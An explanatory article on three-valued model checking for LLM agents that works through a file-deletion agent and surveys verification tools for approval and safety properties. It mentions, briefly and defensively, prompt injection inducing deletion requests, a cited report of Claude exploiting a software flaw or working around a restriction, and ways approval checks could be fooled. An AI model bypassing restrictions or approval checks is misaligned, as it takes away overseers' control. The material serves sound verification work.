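For the approval question, the pessimistic check follows all nine transitions and reaches all six states. In five of them, no deletion has happened, so the implication "file deleted → deletion approved" is true. In the sixth, *deleted*, both "file deleted" and "deletion approved" are true, so the implication holds there too. The formula holds in all six states, so the optimistic check is unnecessary.

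By labelling the state *deleted* "deletion approved", the modeller has already claimed that the orchestrator deletes nothing without approval. The checker adds only that no other reachable state contains a deletion. The answer is therefore only as reliable as the modeller's reading of the orchestrator's code. The checker would do more in a larger model with many tools and many routes to a deletion.

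The checker can answer the logging question with the optimistic check alone. A must-transition leads from received to logged, where "raw request logged" is true, so the property fails even on the most favourable reading. The violation happens before the orchestrator first calls the language model, so the owner can prevent it only by changing the orchestrator.

To find out whether a deletion can happen, the checker searches backwards from the state *deleted*, as it did for the upload program. The pessimistic check uses only must-transitions. It adds *waiting*, because the person can approve, then stops with two states because no must-transition leads into *waiting*. The optimistic check uses all nine transitions, so it also adds *choosing*, *logged* and *received*. The starting state is in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic one, so the verdict is unknown.

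The same calculation gives a value for every other state. "A deletion can happen" is true in waiting and deleted; unknown in received, logged and choosing; and false in answered, where the request is closed.

The question about answering every request contains one temporal formula inside another. The checker first works out the inner formula, AF (request answered), by building a set of states that starts with only *answered*. The pessimistic check adds a state only if all its may-transitions lead into the set. It can't add *choosing*, which has may-transitions to itself and to *waiting*, and it can't add any other state until *choosing* is in the set. The optimistic check adds a state if all its must-transitions lead into the set. It adds *choosing* immediately, because no must-transition leaves that state, and then adds the other four. AF (request answered) is therefore true in *answered*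 and unknown in the other five states.

The checker evaluates the rest of the formula using Kleene's logic. In the state received, "request received" is true and "AF (request answered)" is unknown, so the implication "request received → AF (request answered)" is unknown. In the other states, "request received" is false, so the implication is true. AG takes the minimum of these values, which is unknown.

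The choosing state passed the optimistic test because it had no must-transitions to examine. The hyper-transition from choosing to the set {choosing, waiting, answered} is a better reason for it to pass, because its options include a reply.

For the personal data question, only the answered state matters. The pessimistic check treats "no personal data in reply" as false there and finds that the agent might reach this state through the logged and choosing states. The optimistic check treats the proposition as true and finds no violation, so the verdict is unknown. If the owner established that replies never contain personal data, the verdict would become true. Establishing that they always do would not make it false, because the step from choosing to answered is only a may-transition and the agent might never reply.

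### What evidence comes with a verdict

The owner can't tell from a one-word verdict what to change. Ordinary checkers print a counterexample when a property fails and usually nothing when it holds, but three possible verdicts require more explanation.

When the verdict on a property of all runs is false, the violating run that the optimistic check finds is a definite counterexample. This run doesn't depend on any guess, so every completion has a corresponding run. For the logging question, the run is "received, logged".

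An unknown verdict comes with a possible counterexample, a run from the pessimistic check that violates the property if the missing facts are unfavorable. For the question about answering every request, one such run goes from received to logged to choosing, then stays in choosing forever as the language model keeps searching. For the personal data question, the run goes from received to logged to choosing to answered. Each run points to something specific the owner doesn't know about the language model, but neither shows a fault in the agent.

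The deletion question is whether a suitable run exists, so the roles of the checks are reversed. The optimistic check supplies a possible example: received, logged, choosing, waiting, deleted.

Runs alone can't explain why a property of all runs holds or might hold. *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues, 2017) therefore combines the two checks with formal proofs. Its example is a component of a medical device that measures young patients' stereoacuity, the ability to see depth with two eyes. The designer hasn't decided which level the device assigns in two of the model's states. The property is that after a patient makes an error, the device eventually either certifies a result or assesses the patient at the first level.

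The pessimistic check treats "first level" as false in those two states. It finds a run that enters one of them and stays there forever, with no certificate and no first-level assessment. The optimistic check treats the label as true and finds no violating run, and the method then produces a proof. The proof starts from situations in which the property clearly cannot fail and works backwards to the initial state, using one rule for steps between states and an induction rule for loops. The verdict is "maybe", the method's term for unknown. The designer gets a run showing how the property could fail, a proof showing how it could hold, and the single undecided label on which both depend.

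Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi considered this approach mainly theoretical because it had no practical implementation. They also found that deductive proofs are hard to understand and to relate to a designer's choices. Their tool, TOrPEDO, instead produces a "topological proof", a list of the labels, transitions and initial states on which the result depends. If a revised model keeps everything on the list, a true verdict stays true and an unknown verdict cannot become false, so the designer does not have to rerun the checker.

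They demonstrate all three verdicts on a vacuum-cleaner robot with the states off, idle, moving and cleaning:

- "The robot must be on before it moves" is true. The proof lists the fact that the robot is on in the moving and cleaning states, the fact that it doesn't move in the off and idle states, all the transitions, and the initial state.
- "If the robot is on and stationary, it is sucking up dust" is false. In the definite counterexample, the robot switches on and stays idle forever.
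- "The robot sucks up dust only at the cleaning site" is unknown. In the possible counterexample, the robot keeps moving forever, and the designer hasn't settled whether it sucks up dust while moving or whether it has reached the site by then. The possible proof shows that the designer can change the label "reached the site" in any state except cleaning without making the property false.

A similar proof for the file agent's approval property would list the states where "file deleted" is false, the label "deletion approved" in the state *deleted*, the initial state, and every state's outgoing transitions. It would leave out the labels for logging and personal data. The owner could therefore make the orchestrator remove names and addresses before logging, change the label "raw request logged" to false, and keep the approval result without another check. If giving the language model a new tool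 added a transition from *choosing* to a new state, the owner would have to run the checker again, because the agent might delete a file there without asking.

Menghi and colleagues tested the tool on three example models from the literature, with four variations of each and five properties per example, for a total of 60 cases. The proofs were about 60 per cent smaller than the models. After a model was revised, comparing the new version with the list made another check unnecessary in about 78 per cent of cases. The models were small, and extracting the proofs was slow. *TOrPEDO* (Menghi, Rizzi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the extraction step with a faster one that uses Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver. Even so, the new version could compute proofs within two hours only for models with fewer than 40 states. The file agent's twelve translated states fall within that limit, but a detailed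 model of a real orchestrator could easily exceed it. Its owner could still get verdicts and counterexamples with the usual amount of computation for model checking, but might have to do without the proofs.

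## Why does an answer come out as unknown?

Three of the owner's five questions about the file agent came out unknown, and the owner can't tell from that verdict alone what to do next. Settling a question might take a fact about the language model, a better algorithm, a more detailed model of the orchestrator, or just more time for the checker to finish. These are different kinds of work, so it helps to know which one applies before starting.

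### The answer depends on the language model

Sometimes an answer is unknown because the model doesn't contain enough information to determine it. We can show this by finding two completions that give different answers. For "can a deletion happen?", one completion keeps the step from choosing to waiting and the other drops it, while both keep the steps to choosing and answered. With the step, the agent can reach deleted, so EF (file deleted) is true. Without it, nothing leads into waiting, so the formula is false. Both completions are consistent with the model, so no algorithm could get a definite answer from it.

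The owner's other two unknown answers pass the same test.

| Question | A completion where the answer is yes | A completion where the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deletion happen? | The language model can request a deletion | It never requests one |
| Is every request eventually answered? | It always replies at the first call | It can go on searching forever |
| Does a reply never contain personal data? | No reply contains any | The agent can reply, and the reply contains some |

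But the test applies to the three-valued model, not the real agent, so one of the two completions may describe an agent that cannot exist. It may give the language model information that it never receives, or allow a step that the orchestrator's code prevents. The pair therefore proves that the question can't be settled from the three-valued model, but not yet that the missing fact is about the language model.

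### The checker loses the link between two unknowns

The checker returns unknown for "a deletion can happen or it cannot", even though this is true of any agent. It also returns unknown for "the reply contains personal data or it does not". These statements don't need checking, but the same problem occurs with formulas that do.

Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Automatic Abstraction Using Generalized Model Checking*, give a small example that carries over to the file agent. The formula EF (file deleted) ∧ ¬EF (deletion approved) means that a deletion can happen but an approved deletion cannot. Both halves depend on the uncertain step from *choosing* to *waiting*, so both are unknown at *received*, and so is the whole formula. But both labels are true in the state *deleted*, and neither is true in any other state. In every completion, the agent can therefore reach both labels or neither, so the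 formula is false.

The checker goes wrong here because it records that both halves are unknown but not that they depend on the same missing fact.

It can also miss a link between several different facts. Suppose the modeller gives each state a proposition that is true only in that state, and asks whether choosing has a next state that is choosing, waiting or answered. The agent has to take one of these three steps, but no must-transition leaves choosing, so the answer is unknown. Adding the hyper-transition from choosing to all three states records that the agent must take one of the steps, and the answer becomes true.

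Hardware designers have the same problem with unfinished circuits. Nopper and Scholl (2013), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Incomplete Designs With Flexible Modeling of Unknowns*, check circuits in which some parts are "Black Boxes", with known wiring but unknown contents. In one example, the first output can be 1 only if the box's output is 1, and a one-bit memory passes the box's output on to the third output one clock tick later. So if the first output is 1 now, the third will be 1 at the next tick, whatever is in the box. A step-by-step check can't prove this because it allows for a box output of 1 when it evaluates the first half of the statement and 0 when it evaluates the second half.

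They fix this by making the box's output part of the state, so that it has a single value at any one moment. This can take a lot of computation. They tried it on an arithmetic unit with 256 registers, with boxes in place of the adder, the multiplier and nearly all the registers. When they treated every box this way, only the 2-bit and 4-bit versions finished within a day. When they treated only the adder and the multiplier this way, and used one shared "unknown" for all the hidden registers, every version up to 64 bits finished in under two and a half minutes. It is better to track only the unknowns that the property mentions more than once, directly or indirectly.

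### Checking against every completion

The general solution is to define "unknown" in terms of the completions. Under the thorough semantics, which Bruns and Godefroid introduced, a formula is true at a state if every completion satisfies it, false if no completion does, and unknown only if some do and some don't. All definite answers from the ordinary check stay the same, but some unknown answers become definite.

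Computing these values requires solving the generalized model-checking problem, which is to decide whether at least one completion of a given partial model satisfies a given formula. For a CTL formula φ, there are two steps.

1. Ask whether some completion satisfies φ. If none does, φ is false.
2. Otherwise, ask whether some completion satisfies ¬φ. If none does, φ is true, and if one does, φ is unknown.

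If this procedure returns a definite answer where the ordinary check returned unknown, the model already contained enough information and the step-by-step evaluation lost it.

Godefroid and Piterman illustrate this in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* with a three-line program that calls an unknown function f. The program starts with x = 1 and y = 0, then sets x to 2·f(x) and y to f(y), and finally resets them to 1 and 0. The property is that y is odd right after the calls to f, and that x is odd whenever y is. The ordinary check returns unknown because f(y) could be odd or even. But 2·f(x) is even for any f, so x is even at the point where the property requires both x and y to be odd. Generalized checking therefore finds that no f can satisfy the property. Software checkers such as SLAM and BLAST would instead analyse the code of f in increasing detail, which can take exponentially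 long and may never end. If f were a neural network, there would be no readable code to analyse.

### What the thorough semantics costs

Generalized checking is at least as hard as both model checking and satisfiability, because it contains each as a special case. If nothing in the model is unknown, there is only one system to check, and the problem is ordinary model checking. If the model is the single all-unknown state s⊥, every system is a completion, so the problem is whether any system satisfies the formula. This is satisfiability, which is usually much harder than model checking.

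| Check | Difficulty as the formula grows | Time as the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| CTL, ordinary | linear time | linear |
| CTL, generalized | EXPTIME-complete | quadratic |
| LTL, ordinary | PSPACE-complete | linear |
| LTL, generalized | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| LTL, generalized, with a weaker ordering | EXPSPACE-complete | linear |

PSPACE problems need memory polynomial in the length n of the formula, and EXPSPACE problems may need exponential memory. EXPTIME means time exponential in n, and 2EXPTIME means time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 6, 2ⁿ is 64, but 2 to the power 64 is about 18 billion billion. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

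The 2EXPTIME figure corrects an earlier one. In 2000, Bruns and Godefroid stated that generalized checking for LTL was EXPTIME-complete in the formula and quadratic in the model. In 2008, Godefroid and Piterman showed that it is 2EXPTIME-complete in the formula and polynomial in the model, with a degree that depends on the formula. The original proof used an automaton that guesses how the rest of a run will go. A state with several outgoing steps has several possible continuations, and one guess may not suit them all, so the method could overlook a completion that works. An automaton that never guesses avoids the error but can be exponentially larger.

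Deciding whether a partial model has a completion that satisfies a specification is at least as hard as deciding whether any program could meet a specification, which was already known to be 2EXPTIME-hard. To connect the two problems, Godefroid and Piterman build a partial model in which a program's inputs are known and its outputs are unknown. A completion has to choose an output for every sequence of inputs, so it amounts to a complete strategy for the program. A satisfying completion therefore exists exactly when some program could meet the specification.

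The weaker ordering in the last row compares models by their runs alone, and it lets one settle the unknown labels separately for each run. This makes the check cheaper but also less precise. Suppose that in the waiting state the language model has recorded a prediction of whether the person will approve, and nobody knows what it predicted. Is the prediction always right? Under the usual ordering the answer is false, since the person can go either way and a prediction that suits one outcome is wrong for the other. Under the weaker ordering, each run can have whichever prediction turns out to be right, so the answer is only unknown. (This is Godefroid and Piterman's own example of the difference, put in terms of the file agent.)

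The worst case is usually less of a problem in practice. Formulas are usually short and models large, so how running time grows with the size of the model tends to matter more than how it grows with the length of the formula. Generalized checking takes time linear in the size of the model for safety properties, such as "every deletion is approved", and quadratic time for properties like "every request is eventually answered".

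The thorough semantics wouldn't help with the file agent, though. Each of the owner's three unknown answers has a pair of completions that disagree, so it would return unknown for them too. It helps with formulas in which one missing fact matters in two places, and it makes sense to look for a disagreeing pair before doing the extra computation.

### The completions know too much

A completion can split the choosing state into several copies, so the language model's options can differ between histories. This is right when the histories differ in something the language model can read, but a completion can also make the options depend on facts the language model never receives.

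Suppose the orchestrator tosses a coin after logging each request and, on heads, sends a record of the session to an auditor without telling the language model. The model of the agent now has two copies of choosing, one audited and one not. Could the language model ask for a deletion at its first call when nobody is auditing, but be unable to when somebody is? The correct answer is no, because the language model receives the same text in both cases, so anything it could output in one it could output in the other. This depends on the interface assumption that nothing in the input, such as a slightly different list of tools, reveals the result of the toss. The thorough semantics still returns unknown, because the answer is yes in a completion that keeps the step to waiting only in the unaudited copy, and no in one that keeps it in both.

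One can test for this cause by keeping only the completions in which the component has the same options whenever it has received the same inputs. If these all give the same answer, the result was unknown only because of the excluded completions.

Nopper and Scholl build this restriction into their definitions. A replacement for a Black Box is a circuit that reads only the wires connected to the box. A property is *valid* if it holds for every replacement, and *realizable* if it holds for at least one. In one of their circuits, a box produces the output but can read only a one-bit memory, not the circuit's current input. The property is that the circuit can reach a point from which the next output could be 1 and could also be 0. The box can't distinguish two input sequences that differ only in their last element, so it must produce the same output for both. No replacement therefore satisfies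 the property, but their step-by-step check can't establish that. Circuit synthesis methods that let the box read every signal would wrongly classify the property as realizable.

They also describe an exact method for small boxes. It limits how much memory the box may have, moves that memory outside the box, and represents the rest as a truth table with one row per combination of inputs. Each entry is a variable that keeps its value throughout a run. An ordinary checker then finds which tables satisfy the property. Without the limit on memory, no algorithm can solve the problem for every circuit with several boxes.

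An arbiter is a circuit that gives one client at a time access to a shared resource. For an arbiter with three clients, the method took 0.39 seconds to show that one bit of memory is not enough, which meant ruling out about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ candidate circuits. Showing that two bits are enough took almost seven hours. The truth table doubles in size with every input bit, and a message of twenty characters, at eight bits each, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values. The exact method is therefore far from feasible for a language model, and the owner would have to argue from identical inputs by hand, as with the coin toss.

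### The model leaves out something the code determines

Suppose again that the orchestrator withdraws both tools after the twentieth call. The code now rules out an endless search whatever the language model does, so every request gets an answer. But the six-state model doesn't count calls, so it still contains a run that stays in the choosing state forever. The answer to "Is every request eventually answered?" is still no in the completion that searches forever and yes in the one that replies at once, so the result remains unknown.

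The owner can detect this by replaying the possible counterexample against the real orchestrator, using a script in place of the language model to supply the outputs the run needs. In this example, the script sends repeated search calls, and the orchestrator rejects the twenty-first. This shows that the abstraction is too coarse and that a more detailed one would settle the question. If the orchestrator had accepted every step, the owner would have to examine the language model's behavior to get an answer.

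### Another language model judged the label

The label "personal data in reply" is unknown in the six-state model because nobody has seen the replies. It may stay unknown even after someone has seen them. Ordinary code can't easily detect personal data in free text, so an orchestrator's developers may use a second language model to judge each reply, and that model may not give a clear verdict.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) turn such judgments into logical values in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, an extended version of a 2025 paper. They ask the judge whether it can verify each statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. Each statement therefore gets a pair of values, each of which is true, false or undefined. A value is undefined if the judge times out or doesn't follow the required format.

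| Can verify? | Can refute? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | the judge supports the statement |
| false | true | the judge rejects it |
| true | true | the judge contradicts itself |
| false | false | the judge has no evidence either way |

They combine these values using weak Kleene logic, in which any undefined part makes the whole undefined, just as an error in one spreadsheet cell spreads to every sum that includes it. The strong Kleene logic of three-valued model checking can still give true or false when one part is unknown, if the other parts determine the result.

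| Expression | Strong Kleene | Weak Kleene |
|---|---|---|
| false and unknown | false | unknown |
| true or unknown | true | unknown |
| true and unknown | unknown | unknown |

If the orchestrator blocked the reply and the judge timed out, the statement "the orchestrator blocked the reply, or the reply contains no personal data" is true under strong Kleene and undefined under weak Kleene. The effect would be worse for AG, which joins the values of all reachable states with "and", because under weak Kleene a single undefined state would hide a definite violation elsewhere. Weak Kleene is safe, since it never gives a definite answer that strong Kleene contradicts, but it loses information. It suits statements that have no meaning when a part is missing. A reply either contains someone's address or it doesn't, even if the judge crashes, so for the personal-data label a modeller should record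 unknown and use the strong rules.

This difference never came up in the experiments by Allen and colleagues, who tested six language models on two sets of factual questions. "Undefined" didn't occur once in 14,400 judgments. The models still reached no verdict in 41 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the type of model and the question set. Their judgments were contradictory in about 30 per cent of cases, and in the remaining undecided cases they found no evidence either way. On one set, the contradiction rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's models and about 20 per cent for Anthropic's. The exact figures are a poor guide to a judge in use today, because newer models have long overtaken those tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the questions concerned personal data.

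An owner can check for this cause by having a person read the reply. If the person can easily tell whether it contains personal data, the uncertainty came from the judge.

Clear verdicts can still be wrong. When Allen and colleagues counted only the cases where the judge reached a verdict, the larger models scored about 0.70 and 0.74 on the two sets in macro F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. They store each verdict so that it can't change in the middle of a proof, but this doesn't make it correct. An owner who replaces "unknown" with a judge's verdict gets more definite answers but loses the guarantee that those answers carry over to the real agent.

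### The checker ran out of time

Many tools also print "unknown" when they hit a time or memory limit, which gives no information about the system. When a three-valued check finishes with unknown, it has established that the property fails on the pessimistic reading and holds on the optimistic one, whereas a check that ran out of time has established neither. If rerunning the check on the same model with a higher limit or a different solver changes the answer, the limit was the cause. Verifiers for neural networks time out as well, and a monitor may report "unknown" simply because the run it is watching hasn't finished.

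Recording the pessimistic and optimistic checks separately is useful because one may finish when the other doesn't. If the pessimistic check has failed and the optimistic one has timed out, the verdict can only be false or unknown.

Making more of the system unknown can speed up verification. When Nopper and Scholl checked a complete arithmetic unit with 16 registers, the 6-bit version took about six and a half minutes, and the 8-bit version hit the 12,000-second time limit. They then replaced the adder and the multiplier with Black Boxes, since the property concerned a different operation. The 8-bit proof took 13 seconds, and even the 64-bit version finished in 38 minutes.

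## What can be proved about an agent without looking inside its language model?

Nopper and Scholl could replace an adder with a Black Box because the property they wanted to prove concerned a different operation. Many researchers who verify agents now treat the language model the same way. They assume it may return anything its interface allows, then check what the orchestrator does with each possible output. This method can prove that an agent never deletes a file without approval, whichever language model the agent uses. But it can't answer every kind of question, and its proofs depend on assumptions about the interface that are easy to get wrong.

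### Letting the language model choose anything

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses an "oracle trace", a sequence of everything the agent's own code does not determine. Whenever the program calls a language model, it reads the next entry in the sequence. Other entries stand for random numbers, the time, decisions by human staff, and the order in which several agents' proposals arrive. A proof that assumes nothing about the sequence therefore covers every language model, including one trained or tricked into misbehaving.

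For the file agent, this is the six-state model with all three of the language model's options available at every call. The approval property holds there, so the owner could switch to a newer language model without repeating the check if the orchestrator and tools stay the same. The proof also covers cases where text hidden in a file causes the language model to request a deletion, because the graph already contains that request.

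An ordinary checker treats all three options as steps the agent really can take, whereas in the partial model they are may-transitions only. The method therefore uses the may half of a partial model and leaves out the must half. By the preservation theorem, only some of its results carry over to the real agent, even when every label is known:

| Property | Example | If it holds in the graph | If it fails in the graph |
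|---|---|---|---|
| About all runs | AG (file deleted → deletion approved) | true of the agent | not settled |
| About some run | EF (file deleted) | not settled | false of the agent |
| Mixed | AG EF (request answered) | not settled | not settled |

The mixed property holds in the graph because the "choosing" state has a transition to the "answered" state, but the real language model might never reply. If the property failed in the graph, the real agent might never enter the state that has no path to an answer.

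Suppose the orchestrator also had a tool that empties the recycle bin without approval. A counterexample in which the language model calls this tool might be a false alarm, but most owners would still add an approval step, because it takes little effort and the counterexample shows that nothing in the code prevents the deletion.

False alarms are more of a nuisance with liveness properties. The analysis must always allow for a language model that searches forever, so "every request is eventually answered" fails for any agent whose code doesn't limit the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a static check for such loops. It examines the code, without running it, for feedback paths that can keep triggering costly or state-changing actions without an effective bound.

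*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes much more about the language model. It gives each language-model step a precondition and a postcondition, and assumes that whenever the precondition holds, the step can produce a result that meets the postcondition. The proof language Lean is then used to verify that earlier steps establish the precondition of each later step. In three-valued terms, the assumption supplies must-transitions, because it guarantees that a good result is available at every step. It doesn't exclude bad results, so the proof shows that the workflow can succeed but doesn't rule out harm.

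Across five language models, workflows that passed this check did 11.94 per cent better on average than workflows that failed it, which suggests that the check catches real design mistakes. The result provides little evidence about safety, because the tasks were fixing software and answering questions about research papers.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies the unrestricted chooser to agents built with four common frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Developers using these frameworks lay out an agent as a workflow graph of language-model calls, tools, routers and human approval steps. Agentproof extracts this graph from the framework, so nobody has to write a model by hand.

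The tool then checks rules such as "the agent never calls drop_table". It turns each rule into a small automaton that reads one event at a time and moves to a "violated" state when the events break the rule. It then searches all reachable pairs of a workflow node and an automaton state to determine whether any path leads to a violation. For the file agent and a rule this simple, the search would cover at most twelve pairs.

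Agentproof also has six structural checks. One removes every human step from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. If it isn't, every path to the tool includes a human step. This is similar to the file agent's approval property but weaker, because it doesn't prove that the person agreed. A workflow with a faulty transition from "refused" to "delete" would still pass the check.

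Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects. In an email-sorting workflow, for example, the step that drafts replies to normal-priority mail had no connection to the step that sends them. In a brainstorming workflow, the agents took turns forever because no path led to the exit. Ten of the 18 had no human step, although some of those were low-risk tasks that arguably didn't need one. The developers wrote all the workflows themselves and included mistakes on purpose, so these numbers don't show how common such defects are in practice.

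They also generated ten random runs of each workflow and checked the same rules on those. In one workflow, none of the random runs included a path on which the agent drafts an email without the required review, but the search of the whole graph found it. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since the structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the search includes paths the real agent may never take, and they did not measure how many of the reported violations are false alarms. So a pass on one of the temporal rules is a proof if the graph is correct, but a reported violation could be a real fault or an unknown.

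Other static tools from 2026 cover more code but prove less. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents AgentSecGraph, which traces how untrusted information can reach security-sensitive operations. It analyzed 67 real agent repositories, containing 37,542 source files, in 50.8 minutes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* also describes Agent Audit, which looks for risky data flows, exposed credentials and excessive privileges, and AgentRaft, which follows data between tools to find needless exposure. These tools direct reviewers to suspicious code but don't prove that a property holds on every run.

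*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to a proof. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send email. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason to the user's colleagues. The researchers used Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser tries every run up to a fixed length, to model the tools and the data passing between them. Without any policy, the analyser soon found a run that leaks private data. With rules on data flow and a confirmation step, it found none, and harmless runs remained possible. The check could still miss a violation that needs a run longer than the limit.

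### Checking runs that have already happened

Some work called model checking examines only recorded runs. AgentVerify, a framework from April 2026, treats the language model as an unpredictable "oracle" inside a finite-state machine, which is the same as the unrestricted chooser. But its best result came from a component that checks the log of a finished run against temporal formulas. Even a thorough check of this kind covers only the logged run, so the agent could still break the same rule in a later one.

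AgentVerify's developers tested it on 15 synthetic scenarios.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AgentVerify's check of recorded runs | 86.67% |
| Separate conditions before and after each action | 80.00% |
| Hand-written rules applied during the run | 46.67% |
| A neural classifier trained on logs | 13.33% |

The top two methods differ by only one of the 15 scenarios, and the developers found no significant difference between them in their own statistical test. They took the classifier's poor score as confirmation that verifying a language model's outputs directly is intractable. The classifier was a version of BERT, a small, old language model, trained on 200 logs, so its score is very weak evidence of what a current model could do. Two other versions of AgentVerify scored 26.67 and 6.67 per cent. Dantas and colleagues rated 12 of their 38 studies, including AgentVerify, as having a high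 risk of bias.

*VReAct* (2026) adds a layer of checks to an agent. The checks concern "one artifact of one execution", and the paper claims no formal guarantee about all executions.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) measured how many violations a test misses when it tries only some of the possible cases. It used 832 sets of clinical rules and state machines, all symbolic and without a language model. Of these, 612 violated a safety property. A constraint solver found all 612 violations and raised no false alarms. Testing each item with a thousand random inputs or event sequences missed 43. Random testing did worst where a violation needed many conditions or events to coincide, finding only 35.7 per cent of the violations at depth twelve.

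A leading language model, given the same rules and asked for a verdict, also found all 612. The solver's advantage was that when it reported a rule set safe, it had a proof covering every possible input, whereas the language model's verdict came with no such guarantee. The solver was also faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per item compared with the language model's 5.9 seconds.

### What a true answer takes for granted

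A proof that allows the language model to make any choice depends on at least five assumptions about the interface. None of them concerns how the model behaves, so the owner can examine them all by ordinary means, such as reading the code and restricting permissions.

The check assumes that every effect the agent has on the world passes through an action in the model. A search tool that could also delete files would break this assumption. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around a restriction. The assumption can also become false after the check, since some frameworks let a program add agents or change transitions while it runs. Xavier and colleagues point out that the changed graph must then be verified again.

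The orchestrator must check an action's arguments as well as its name. If a person approves the deletion of an old draft and the orchestrator then takes the file name from the language model's next message, the agent may delete a different file. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) lists two similar sources of unsafe tool calls: a parameter left over from an earlier step, and a search with several matches from which the agent silently picks one. Agentproof's static rules match tool names, so a ban on the drop_table tool wouldn't stop a general database tool from running the same command. For the file agent, the label "deletion approved" has to mean that a person approved deleting this particular file. The orchestrator can ensure this by saving the request the person saw and carrying it out unchanged.

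A third assumption is that the tools behave as the model describes. In the six-state model, file search is read-only. A later version of the tool might delete temporary files, and the checker could not detect this. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which descriptions of a tool's behaviour are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues note that the standard advises treating tools as untrusted. They propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how trustworthy its output is. A company can probably trust such labels on its own tools. For tools from an open market, they suggest relying on trusted vendors or certifying the labels first.

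The model also needs to include any other state that affects what the code does, such as saved settings. For the approval property, it can leave out the contents of the conversation and of retrieved documents, as long as they affect only the language model's choice. Suppose the orchestrator reads the list of actions that need approval from a file, and treats a missing file as an empty list. The language model outputs a request to delete that file, and a person who doesn't recognise the name approves it. From then on, the agent can delete anything without approval. The six-state model has no state in which the file is missing, so the checker would still report that every deletion is approved.

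To prove where information can go, a modeller must also represent the conversation, because once a tool's output is in the language model's input, it can influence everything that follows. For example, proving that the calendar agent never emails private details requires recording whether such details have already entered the conversation. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy of blocking all email once the agent has listed the user's events.

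Finally, the labels must match the facts. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) discusses the rule that an agent must not mark a customer's consent as logged without explicit consent. A program could easily read the field where the agent records this, but because the agent writes that field itself, the check would show only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented. The paper's method accepts only fields that the surrounding infrastructure produces and the agent can't write. Similarly, "deletion approved" should depend on a person pressing a button, never on the language model's report that the user agreed.

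In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake an approval step called "manager_signoff" for a language-model call and might raise a false alarm. More seriously, it would treat a language-model step called "humanise_text" as a human step, so the workflow could pass a check for human approval with nobody involved.

### Is it the right formula?

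Even with a faithful model, the checker can prove the wrong thing if the formula doesn't mean what its author intended. Agentproof's example policy "Deploy approval" has this problem. Its formula is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which in Agentproof's rule language means that after a deployment, an approval must come before the next deployment. An agent satisfies this rule if it deploys first and asks for approval afterwards, or if it deploys once and never asks. The checker would pass both agents without warning an owner who wanted approval before deployment.

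*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* gives a related example from medicine. Guidance on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy calls for urgent treatment if either of two readings is too high. The researchers deliberately encoded the treatment rule with "and" instead of "or", and the solver found a patient with one high reading whom the rule left untreated. It caught the error because the safety property still used "or". If the property had contained the same mistake, the solver would have proved the faulty rule safe.

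Many owners will want to write their requirements in English and have a language model translate them into temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues identify translation as the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, kept the meaning of the original. These figures are a reason for caution, but they don't measure translation into temporal logic, and newer language models may well do better. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty, "Very Low", because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They expect further studies to produce substantially different numbers.

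*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate both the system and the property. Each test case described a task and a proposed plan in English. GPT-5, since superseded, turned the plan into a Kripke structure and the goal into an LTL formula, and the model checker NuSMV decided whether the plan was valid. The verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3 out of 100. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it scored 99.65 and took about a third of the time.

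Using model checking thus made the verdicts slightly less accurate. It could still be worthwhile if it produced a trustworthy proof, but in several cases GPT-5 wrote a formal model that passed the check without fully capturing the plan. A language model that misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in the formal model and in the formula, and the checker will find that the two agree.

Some of these errors are easy to look for. *Not Self-Decidable* describes an obligation with three clauses whose check covered only one, which a reviewer could notice by comparing the obligation with the check line by line. An owner can also test whether a formula is true for a trivial reason. "Every deletion is approved" would hold in any model without a deletion, such as one where the modeller forgot to include it. For the file agent, the checker returned unknown, not false, for "a deletion can happen",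 so the model contains a possible deletion and the approval result isn't trivially true. The owner can also break the model on purpose by changing "deletion approved" to false in the state *deleted*. If the checker still returns true, something is wrong with the formula.

### Has anyone used three values?

As far as a search of recent preprints shows, nobody has yet run full three-valued model checking on a language-model agent. The search wasn't exhaustive and could have missed something. Several existing tools do use the word "unknown" or something like it, but with other meanings:

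| Work | What has the third value | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramani and colleagues | the verdict on a plan | NuSMV could not parse the translation | the scores leave it out |
| *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* | the verdict on a rule set | the solver could not decide within its limits | it never counts as proof of safety |
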